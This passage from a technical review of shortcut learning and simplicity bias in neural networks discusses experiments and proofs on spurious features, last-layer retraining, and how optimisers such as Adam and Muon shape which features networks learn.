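The networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training set but only 94.0% to 94.9% on new data. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to 50%. When trained without that coordinate on the same number of examples, the same kinds of network reached about 100% test accuracy. The training data were enough to identify a better rule, which the networks could represent and learn, but the presence of a simpler feature kept them from learning it.

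Training error in this experiment was close to zero, but not exactly zero. A threshold on the linear coordinate misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and the networks must have memorised most of these, which left little gradient for learning the slabs. The experiment doesn't prove that the failure is permanent, but the search allowed up to ten million updates per run.

Averaging several networks did not help either. Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative in half of the examples, so a classifier using only that coordinate could reach at most 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the same coordinate and misclassified the same examples. On data with only 5-slabs, single networks also had about 75% test accuracy, since the training set was small, but ensembles of five and ten scored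 about 15 and 20 points higher because networks trained from different random seeds used different slabs. Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view explanation of ensembles therefore applies only when the features are of comparable difficulty, since an ensemble can't recover a feature that none of its members learned.

Morwani and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in networks trained on fixed ResNet-50 features. When two networks trained on two-class Imagenette differed only in their random seeds, the less accurate one also made about 96% of the more accurate one's mistakes. This overlap fell to about 79% when the second network was trained only on the directions the first had not used. The averaged predictions of this second pair were also much more robust to random noise.

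The closest parallel in real images is *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue scans and fabrics. Any image can be split into low-frequency components, which describe gradual changes such as shading, and high-frequency components, which describe fine detail. Networks trained on the full images relied mostly on a few low-frequency components. Removing these components from both training and test images increased ordinary test accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

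Accuracy rose although the images contained less information, so the networks had not made the best use of the full images. Simplicity bias is a plausible reason, but low-frequency components make up most of the variation in an image, and removing them might also make training easier in other ways.

### How a shortcut delays a more complex target

Qiu and colleagues also use data with a known target, and they can adjust both the complexity of the shortcut and how often it matches the label. Each input is a list of n random signs. The core feature is the product, or parity, of c of them and always equals the label. The shortcut is the parity of s other signs, with s smaller than c, and equals the label in a share α of examples. XOR is the parity of two signs. Parities get harder to learn as the number of signs increases, because no smaller group of the relevant signs gives any information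 about the label.

The networks had two layers and 100 neurons, and were trained on fresh examples at every step. Each network was tested on balanced data, in which the shortcut is right half the time, to see which feature it used.

The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or more often right. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. Increasing α made little difference up to a certain value, but beyond it the training time rose steeply.

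Two calculations help to explain this. At the start of training, the gradient on the shortcut's signs exceeds the gradient on the core signs by a factor of roughly

(2α − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

With 100 signs in total, α = 0.9 and a shortcut that has two signs fewer than the core feature, this is about 80 (ignoring constants). The network therefore learns the shortcut first. Once its confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right, the core gradient is smaller than it would be without a shortcut, by a factor of

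4α(1 − α)

This factor is 0.96 for α = 0.6, 0.75 for α = 0.75, 0.36 for α = 0.9 and 0.04 for α = 0.99. A slowdown of this form is barely noticeable for weak shortcuts and severe for strong ones, similar to the curve in the experiments.

The delay always ended in these runs, even at α = 0.99. By contrast, the networks of Shah and colleagues still relied on a feature with 95% accuracy at the end of training, probably because they were trained on a fixed dataset and could memorise the exceptions. In further experiments with limited data, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with lower final accuracy.

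### Both features remain, in separate neurons

A network keeps the shortcut even after it learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, found that neurons split into shortcut neurons and core neurons. The shortcut neurons kept large weights on the shortcut's signs throughout training. The core neurons started with small weights on those signs and gradually developed large weights on the core signs.

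As in the XOR proof, large shortcut weights determine when a neuron is active. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient on the neuron's core signs is then zero, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

For images, where nobody can tell by inspection which weights belong to which feature, they retrained only the last layer, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. Few neurons had large weights in both retrained layers. This is weaker evidence than inspecting the weights directly, because a retrained last layer may use different neurons than the original network did.

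Retraining also showed how well a network still represented the shortcut. The shortcut became harder to recover as the network learned the core feature when α was around 0.6, but it stayed easy to recover when α was high, even after long training and with a penalty on large weights.

To see why, suppose the core feature contributes a margin of γ_c to every example, while the shortcut adds γ_s when it is right and subtracts γ_s when it is wrong. The average logistic loss is then

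α · log(1 + e^(−(γ_c + γ_s))) + (1 − α) · log(1 + e^(−(γ_c − γ_s)))

When γ_c is zero, the best γ_s is the balance point from LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, log(α/(1 − α)), or 2.2 for α = 0.9. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls, but only to half that value, 1.1. Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero in the limit, but that doesn't follow from this formula. For α = 0.6, the best γ_s starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2. A strong shortcut therefore still lowers the loss slightly by making the network more confident on the majority, even when the core feature already determines every prediction.

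The two stages of learning may also be less distinct in practice than they are with parities. Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with staircase functions, which depend on the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Networks learn such a sum one term at a time, but they learned a seven-term shortcut and a 14-term core feature simultaneously. Methods such as Just Train Twice then worked badly. At every stopping time tested, the examples they selected as the minority and the true minority shared less than half of their combined members.

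### How much data it takes to switch

With a fixed training set, the number of examples should determine whether relying on the shortcut is worthwhile. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. If the rule takes L bits to describe and each label then takes c more bits on average, the total is

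L + N · c

A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate one has a small c. The complex rule gives the shorter message once N exceeds

(L_complex − L_simple) / (c_simple − c_complex)

Suppose the complex rule is always right and takes 2,000 bits more to describe. If the simple rule is right 75% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.81 bits per label, so the switch to the complex rule comes at about 2,500 examples. If it is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per label, and the switch comes at about 4,300 examples.

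To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative. They started with very few examples, added more in stages, and summed the amounts by which the loss on new examples exceeded the final network's loss. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

The test images were coloured handwritten digits, and the label indicated whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit always determined the label, and the colour matched the label in 75% of images. Networks trained on small sets relied on colour, while those trained on larger sets relied on the shape of the digit. When the colour was less reliable, networks switched to shape at smaller training set sizes, as the formula predicts. Relying on colour is an error here, rather than a choice between equally accurate features, because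 the colour is wrong in a quarter of the images.

More training data can also move a network away from the intended feature. In another setting, 15% of the labels did not match the digit. The colour alone did not predict the label, because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A pattern of pixels at the edge of each image indicated which meaning applied, but the network had to memorise 100 such patterns to use it. Networks relied on the digit with training sets of intermediate size and on the pattern and colour with large ones. The pattern and colour predicted the given labels in the training data better than the digit did, but relying on them would be harmful if the patterns changed after training.

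Across all settings, the predicted and observed training set sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976, which strongly supports the theory, within limits. The estimate of L comes from training the same kind of network on each feature separately, so the theory predicts which of two features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone, but doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, whereas the networks changed gradually and used both features in between. All the tests used small fully connected networks, because the estimates require training a new network for every training set size.

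### Transformers and fully connected networks compared

The choice between features also depends on the type of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and three-layer fully connected networks on parities. Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. Proposals include having few linear pieces, having low frequency, and being easy to read from an untrained network. Paren avoids the question by giving every feature the same form. Each feature is the parity of half the bits in its own block of the input, and features with longer blocks are less available. Paren sets predictivity separately, by making the parity disagree with the label in a chosen share of examples.

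With a single, perfectly predictive feature and 8,000 training examples, both types of network reliably learned blocks of up to 16 bits. Paren then trained networks for ten times as long on data that combined one perfect feature with five weak ones. Each weak feature was right in 60% of examples, and a majority vote of all five would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both types of network reached about 99.9% accuracy, apparently on the training set, but struggled to use the perfect feature when its block had ten bits or more. When the weak features had only two bits each, the networks struggled only if the perfect feature's block had 14 bits or more.

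This is again an error, because only the perfect feature accounts for all the labels. The weak features' ability to predict some of the labels may not be the whole cause, because adding these features also adds bits to the input, which makes the right bits harder to find and the examples easier to memorise.

Simplicity bias was much weaker when Paren used two features of more similar difficulty. The first had eight bits and predicted the label correctly in 85% of examples. The second had between six and 12 bits and was correct in 50% to 100% of examples. With at least 80,000 training examples, both types of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. Neither feature was linear, so neither had the head start that the linear coordinate had in Shah and colleagues' data. When the second feature was perfectly predictive, a network that relied on the first would also have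 had to memorise 12,000 exceptions in a set of 80,000, compared with about 2,000 for Shah and colleagues' networks.

The two types of network differed most when they received fresh examples at every step. In the experiment with five weak features, fresh examples made the fully connected networks more accurate in every case, but the transformers often became less accurate and failed to learn the perfect feature when it was complex. Because the networks never saw an example twice, this failure would appear in the training error.

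Paren found the same contrast with a single 18-bit feature and 10,000 training steps. A transformer trained on 2,400 examples reached 99.3% training accuracy but only 53.7% test accuracy, so it had memorised its data. With 80,000 examples, both accuracies were about 50% after 10,000 steps and 100% after 100,000. The larger training set slowed learning, but the transformer still learned the target.

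Overall, the transformers did better than the fully connected networks with unreliable features and worse with long ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, used a different learning rate, and were trained with dropout and weight decay, unlike the fully connected networks.

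## Measurements on trained image classifiers: is the right feature missing or only unused?

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may have no neurons that detect waterbirds, or it may detect them but give the background more weight. Its accuracy is equally low in both cases.

In most image classifiers, many layers turn an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one of these numbers is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 3, the output for a waterbird on land is 1 − 3 = −2, which wrongly indicates a landbird. With weights of 3 and 1, the output is 3 − 1 = +2, which is correct. The core feature was present but underused, and changing two weights fixed the error. If the first number did not exist, changing the last layer's weights would not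 help.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a test, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting. As Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the other weights.
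3. Run held-out images through the frozen layers and record the resulting numbers. The held-out set has equally many images from every group, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to these numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The table gives test accuracies for a ResNet-50 on the two image sets and for BERT, a language model, on the two text sets. All the networks were pre-trained on other data.

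| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, these results are close to those of GroupDRO (91.4% and 88.9%), which trains the whole network. The network could not have learned the core feature from the balanced images alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

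Another test, which needs no retraining, replaces the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. This raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any minority examples improved from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network's output for a full image was also roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the example with two weights.

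Retraining the last layer can also work less well on images the network has already seen. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% when the new last layer was fitted to a balanced selection of the original training images, but 89.0% when the network had never seen the minority images in that selection. A likely reason is that a network memorises its minority examples, so its features for them differ from those for new images of the same kind. On Waterbirds, the two versions did about equally well (90.2% and 89.9%).

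### How much comes from pre-training

A pre-trained network may already detect birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by fitting a new last layer to networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pre-trained on a larger collection that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

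Waterbirds is weak evidence about what gradient descent learns from data with a shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from random weights, retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The training set is probably too small for a network to learn good bird detectors from it alone.

CelebA is more informative. When a network was trained on it from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. A pre-trained ResNet-50 that had never trained on CelebA reached 73.1%. Training on CelebA must therefore have produced useful detectors for hair colour, even though the network's original last layer used them poorly.

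Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of these two data sets and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. They saw no consistent difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Pre-training can also change which feature a network relies on without retraining. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to tell dogs from cats depended on a colour shortcut, while one pre-trained on ImageNet depended more on the animal.

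### Why the last layer underweights a feature

If the core feature is present, methods that improve worst-group accuracy may work mainly by changing the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues found this for GroupDRO. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.8% for plain training. After they retrained the last layer of each model on balanced data, the GroupDRO model reached 90% and the plainly trained model reached 91.1%, so GroupDRO had not produced better features.

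Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a last layer trained on unbalanced data favours the shortcut. They study linear classifiers on fixed features, which gradient descent drives towards the max-margin solution. Let λₖ be the variance of the features along direction k, and vₖ the typical size of that direction's contribution to the output. The max-margin classifier fits every training example with the smallest possible value of

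v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

Suppose the core feature has a variance of 1 and the shortcut a variance of 25. A contribution of size 1 then requires a squared weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.04 on the shortcut. The same bias toward large coordinates caused the linear model's error in the two-point example, but here the coordinates are features inside a network.

Whitening removes the preference by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance. Holstege and colleagues simulated a shortcut that was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label in 90% of examples. For data with more noise coordinates than examples, their theorem gives the weights in the limit of very large data sets. With these weights and the simulation's settings, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the output and the shortcut about 0.02. Whitening also improved robustness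 on standard benchmarks and requires no group labels, but it can't supply a feature that the earlier layers don't provide.

### How much the earlier layers lose

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage from a shortcut a better last layer can repair. They trained one network on clean data, where the shortcut did not predict the label, and a second on data where the shortcut matched the label in at least 127 of every 128 images. A third network shared every layer but the last with the second, and they trained its last layer on clean data throughout.

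A ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error of 2.1% on clean test images after clean training and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. Training only the last layer on clean data removed 67% of the difference. The remaining third, about five percentage points, came from earlier layers that had lost information about the bird. Across three data sets and four pre-trained architectures, this remainder was between 12% and 33% of the added error. Most of the added error therefore came from a feature that was present but unused, and the rest came from part of the feature being missing.

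Some information missing from the last layer's input may still be present in earlier layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of different layers. On coloured digits, with plenty of data from the test distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final features by 16.8 percentage points. For a vision transformer, the advantage was only 1.1 points. On Waterbirds, the final features did about as well as those one layer earlier (93.9% and 94.0%).

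The differences were larger when Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers to the original, unbalanced training images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 79.4% with the final features to 87.1% with the best earlier layer, and on CelebA it rose from 56.0% to 82.0%. They suggest that the final features are too specialised to the training set, possibly because the network has memorised minority examples. However, they chose the layer using validation data from the test distribution. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) also reports higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks after retraining a classifier on features from all layers.

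A feature can also be present but mixed with the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied MNIST-CIFAR images, which combine a photograph that determines the label with a digit that serves as the shortcut. They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change after plain training, 81.6% after retraining the last layer, and 95.6% in a network trained on data with uninformative digits.

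Chew and Wang traced the problem to a step just before the last layer. Each channel responded to the digit in some places and to the photograph in others, and the network then averaged the channel over the whole image. A last layer that receives only these averages can't reduce the digit's influence without losing information about the photograph. When they replaced the averaging with a module that learns which locations to weight, and trained it with a new last layer on balanced data, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The information about the photograph was present before the averaging, so whether a feature counts as missing depends on which part of the network one retrains.

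### Finding the features a network uses from its gradients

Retraining shows what a network could use, but measuring how its output responds to small changes in the input shows what it does use. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compute the gradient of the output with respect to each image's pixels, take the outer product of this gradient with itself, and average the resulting matrices over the training images. The diagonal of the average matrix gives the average squared sensitivity to each pixel. For the function 3x₁ + x₂, the diagonal would be 9 and 1.

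They propose that training makes the product of each layer's weight matrix with itself, formed in the same way, proportional to this average for the layer's inputs. On four CelebA tasks, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97 in the first layer. They prove the relation only for special forms of training, such as training one layer at a time from zero weights.

In one experiment, a fully connected network trained on 40,000 CelebA images to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick reached 90.79% test accuracy, but its averaged gradients were largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one individual reduced accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, to about 87%. Replacing the eye region where the gradients were largest reduced it by 27.22 points, to about 64%. The network may have used eye make-up, which people often wear with lipstick.

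The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the method selected the eye pixels for their influence on the output. But the 87% accuracy with uninformative lips is strong evidence by itself that the network hardly needed them. The accuracy doesn't show whether the network lacked a lipstick detector or just gave it little weight. To find out, one could retrain the last layer on images in which eye make-up does not predict lipstick.

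The same method shows how a shortcut can make test accuracy misleading. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to pictures of planes and trucks, and the star's colour depended on the class. A network fitted nearly all the training images while its test accuracy was still about 80%. With further training, test accuracy rose to 99.38% as the averaged gradients concentrated on the star. The network had improved by learning the shortcut, which the test images also contained, although the late rise in test accuracy looks like grokking.

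### How well the measurements agree with the proofs

The proofs predict that the core feature's growth depends heavily on how many exceptions to the shortcut the training set contains. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this number in a five-class dataset of coloured digits and trained a small convolutional network on it from random weights.

| Training images whose colour matches the class | Worst group, before retraining | Worst group, after retraining |
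|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation between colour and class, the same network reached 94.5% accuracy. At 95% correlation, it therefore had nearly all the information about shape that it needed, although its own predictions were poor. This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of a minority group that makes up a fixed share of the data, in which the core feature continues to grow after the shortcut has stopped, and with the separate core and shortcut neurons that Qiu and colleagues observed. When few or no training examples break the shortcut, the core feature gets little or no gradient once the shortcut fits the data, and the features in the experiment were worse in that case.

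The change is sharper on the MNIST-CIFAR images, where Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the photograph. Retraining did not recover the photograph's class with high accuracy when the digit and label were perfectly correlated, but at correlations of 99% and 95% it came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the photographs alone. The two results are compatible because Shah and colleagues had tested only the perfect correlation.

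A retrained last layer can also succeed by using features that the network learned for another purpose. To measure this baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the digits in the top half of such images, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom half. Accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom half held other digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs. Networks trained on both halves with a perfect correlation did no better than the baseline on clothing and photographs, so they may not have learned the core feature at all in those cases, but they reached 99% accuracy on pairs of digits. Networks trained with correlations of 99% and 95% exceeded the baseline on all three kinds of image, which is better evidence that training produced core features.

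Theorems about early training compare how fast features grow, so they are less informative about what retraining can recover. A core feature that grows slowly at first may still be strong enough to decode at the end of training, and a linear classifier can amplify a weak response if the noise is even weaker.

### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Balancing the held-out images requires knowing what the shortcut is. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined earlier reports that retraining helps even without balanced groups. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining helped significantly only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was also similar to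 that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance, and the two correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Balancing the held-out images for one shortcut may leave another, unknown shortcut that still predicts the label. The new last layer can rely on it, and accuracy on the known groups won't reveal this if the test images contain the same shortcut. High worst-group accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the network can classify images without the shortcut that the researchers balanced, but not that its remaining features are the intended ones.

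Balancing can also introduce a new shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To balance the groups for retraining and testing, they pasted patches into malignant images.

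| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Part of this change may come from class balance rather than patches. The training set had about 7.5 times as many benign images as malignant ones, while the retraining set had equal numbers. The new last layer would therefore classify more lesions as malignant regardless of patches, which would raise accuracy on malignant lesions and lower it on benign ones.

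The last row is harder to explain this way. Before retraining, pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions barely changed accuracy, but after retraining it raised accuracy by about 13 points. The new last layer may have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of cancer. Le and colleagues also found that some neurons the retrained classifier still used responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when both were present.

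In that case, the researchers at least knew about the patches. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies traces that cameras leave in images. These can act as shortcuts in large, general-purpose training sets and interfere with the models trained on them. People can't easily see the traces, so they are unlikely to think of balancing a data set by camera.

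## Changing the training procedure while keeping the data

Suppose two training procedures start from the same network and examples, and both reach zero training error, but only one recovers the target function. The data and architecture alone can't explain the failure, because the other procedure succeeded with both. Data augmentation changes the examples, and progressive data expansion changes when the network sees them. Other methods keep the whole training set and change how the weights respond to it, by rescaling the gradient, blocking some directions in the weights, or counting some examples more heavily.

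### Adam can fit noise where gradient descent learns the feature

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, instead moves each weight by

η · m / √v

where η is the step size, m is a running average of that weight's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is close to +1 or −1. Every weight then moves by about η per step, whether its gradient is 10 or 0.001.

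In *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) prove that this rescaling can make a network memorise noise. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One patch holds the core feature y·v, where y is the label and v is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The other holds random noise of typical size σ_p in s randomly chosen coordinates, plus a small copy of the feature with the opposite sign, −α·y·v. The network resembles those in the earlier patch-data proofs, and both algorithms use weight decay.

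With high probability, gradient descent and Adam both reach zero training error from the same initial weights. The network trained by gradient descent has a test error close to zero, while the one trained by Adam does no better than chance on test data.

The numbers in their simulation show why. The noise had s = 100 nonzero coordinates with σ_p = 0.1, so a noise vector was about as long as the feature. Under Adam, a neuron's response to the feature can grow by only η per step, because the feature occupies a single coordinate. Its response to a noise vector can grow by about 8η per step, which is η times the sum of the absolute values of the vector's 100 nonzero coordinates.

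Gradient descent learns a feature faster when many examples share it, as in the earlier patch-data proofs, and here all 100 training examples of a class share the feature. Adam's rescaling removes this advantage because a coordinate moves equally fast whether one example or 100 contribute to its gradient.

Adam learns the feature for a few steps, but the faint wrong-sign copy in the noise patches then reverses this. As the network memorises the noise patches, it becomes more sensitive to everything in them, including the copy. In the simulation, α was 0.2 and the activation function was cubic, so the gradient on the first coordinate should change direction once the noise response exceeds about 2.2 times the feature response. The weight on the feature ends up with the wrong sign, so the feature in a new example supports the wrong class. This explains why Adam's test error in the simulation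 was 88.4%, worse than guessing, while gradient descent's was 0%.

More training doesn't repair the failure. Zou and colleagues show that weight decay limits the size of the weights later in training but preserves the pattern the network has already learned, however many steps follow. They also prove that, with any positive weight decay, the two algorithms reach nearly the same solution when the loss is convex, as in a linear model with logistic loss, because the regularized loss has only one minimum.

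The result depends on how the feature is spread over the coordinates. If the same feature occupied 100 coordinates at 0.1 each, Adam would increase the response to it by 10η per step, slightly faster than the response to noise. The theorem also assumes that noise vectors almost never share a coordinate, which for 200 examples requires well over a billion coordinates per patch. The simulation had only 1,000 coordinates per patch, so any two noise vectors shared about ten, but Adam still failed.

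### Small batches can remove Adam's failure

Zou and colleagues' theorem covers Adam when every step uses the full training set, but practitioners use small batches. In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study nearly the same data and prove that Adam's test error depends on the batch size. If each batch contains a fixed share of the training set, Adam still fits the training data but has chance-level test error. If the batches are small enough, both training and test error are close to zero.

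Suppose there are 200 examples in batches of ten. The feature appears in every batch, so its weight gets a consistent gradient at all 20 steps of each pass through the data. The noise in a particular example produces a gradient at only one of those steps. Over the other 19, that gradient gradually fades from Adam's running averages, until only weight decay still acts on the noise weights. Weight decay's gradient is tiny, but Adam rescales it to a full-sized step, which pushes the noise weights back towards zero.

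Small-batch gradient descent closely follows full-batch gradient descent if the steps are small. This is not true of Adam, so a proof about full-batch Adam may not apply to the small-batch version that practitioners use.

Tang and colleagues also trained two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and found that test error rose sharply above a certain batch size. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that the networks memorised noise in the way the proof describes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern image networks do well with large batches, so architecture and other training settings probably matter too.

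### Muon learns strong and weak components together

Muon is a newer optimiser that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of components that each map one input direction to one output direction, and a component's singular value is its strength. Muon computes the usual update for a layer, then sets all the update's nonzero singular values to approximately 1, so that its strong and weak components end up with about the same strength.

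Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare this with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network, building on a result by Vasudeva and colleagues. Let s be the strength of a component in the target and σ its current strength in the network. Under gradient flow,

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, which start out tiny. A component therefore grows slowly at first, and learning it takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon discards the size of the gradient, so each layer's strength grows at a constant rate. The product of the two layers is then t² until it reaches s.

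The table applies these formulas to components with target strengths of 4 and 1. For gradient flow, both start at 0.001.

| Time | Gradient flow: strong | Gradient flow: weak | Simplified Muon: strong | Simplified Muon: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

Gradient flow almost finishes learning the strong component before the weak one becomes noticeable. Simplified Muon learns both at the same rate and finishes the weak one first. (The time units of the two methods aren't comparable.) Both methods reach the same function here, but in a nonlinear network the order can affect the outcome, because features learned early reduce the gradient for the rest.

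### Which optimiser relies less on a shortcut depends on the data

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by training small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. They then evaluated the networks on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwritten one. The network trained with SGD classified images by the handwritten digit more often than by the pixel, while the one trained with Muon used the pixel more often. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but used them differently.

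Earlier studies had reported that SGD's preference for simple features makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain a shortcut. In this experiment, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel used in training was faint, but lower accuracy when it was brighter. SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which helps when that is the digit but hurts when it is the pixel. These comparisons used each network's best accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires test images without the shortcut.

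In another of their experiments, two training procedures fitted the same data with different functions. A linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but it saw only 14 of the 49 combinations during training. Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the unseen combinations, because it had learned a shared representation of the four numbers. The one trained with simplified Muon had memorised each training combination separately and failed on the unseen ones.

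The same contrast appeared in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle in steps of different sizes. It generalised to an unseen step size when trained with SGD, but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW. However, SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have, so the result is weak evidence about real language models.

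### Training again without the dominant directions

Yunis removes the strongest components instead of giving all components equal weight. After training a network to convergence, Yunis records the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, then trains a new network on the same data while keeping its weights and gradients perpendicular to those directions. Each further round adds three more forbidden directions per matrix. The method, a form of projected gradient descent, assumes that the strongest directions carry the simplest features.

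Yunis tested the method with a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, where networks normally ignore the photograph. Training error was close to zero in every round. In the first rounds, replacing the digit with one from the other class made nearly every prediction wrong, while replacing the photograph changed almost nothing. In later rounds, replacing the photograph made more than 60% of predictions wrong. The forbidden directions from the first round were detectors for whole digits, and the next ones picked out finer and finer curves. So the network used the photograph only after it had lost most of the information about the digit.

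The same data and architecture can therefore produce a network that relies on the photograph. But the later networks didn't classify ordinary MNIST-CIFAR images any better. According to the main text, their error on new images rose because the photograph is harder to classify, although according to a figure caption the error fell, which doesn't fit this explanation. The later networks also learned only a little more about the photographs. A linear classifier fitted to the middle layers of five networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones.

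The network did not learn to use the photograph when trained on the same data with Muon. This does not necessarily contradict the theory that Muon treats components equally, because that theory is about linear networks and telling a car from a truck probably takes more than one linear direction.

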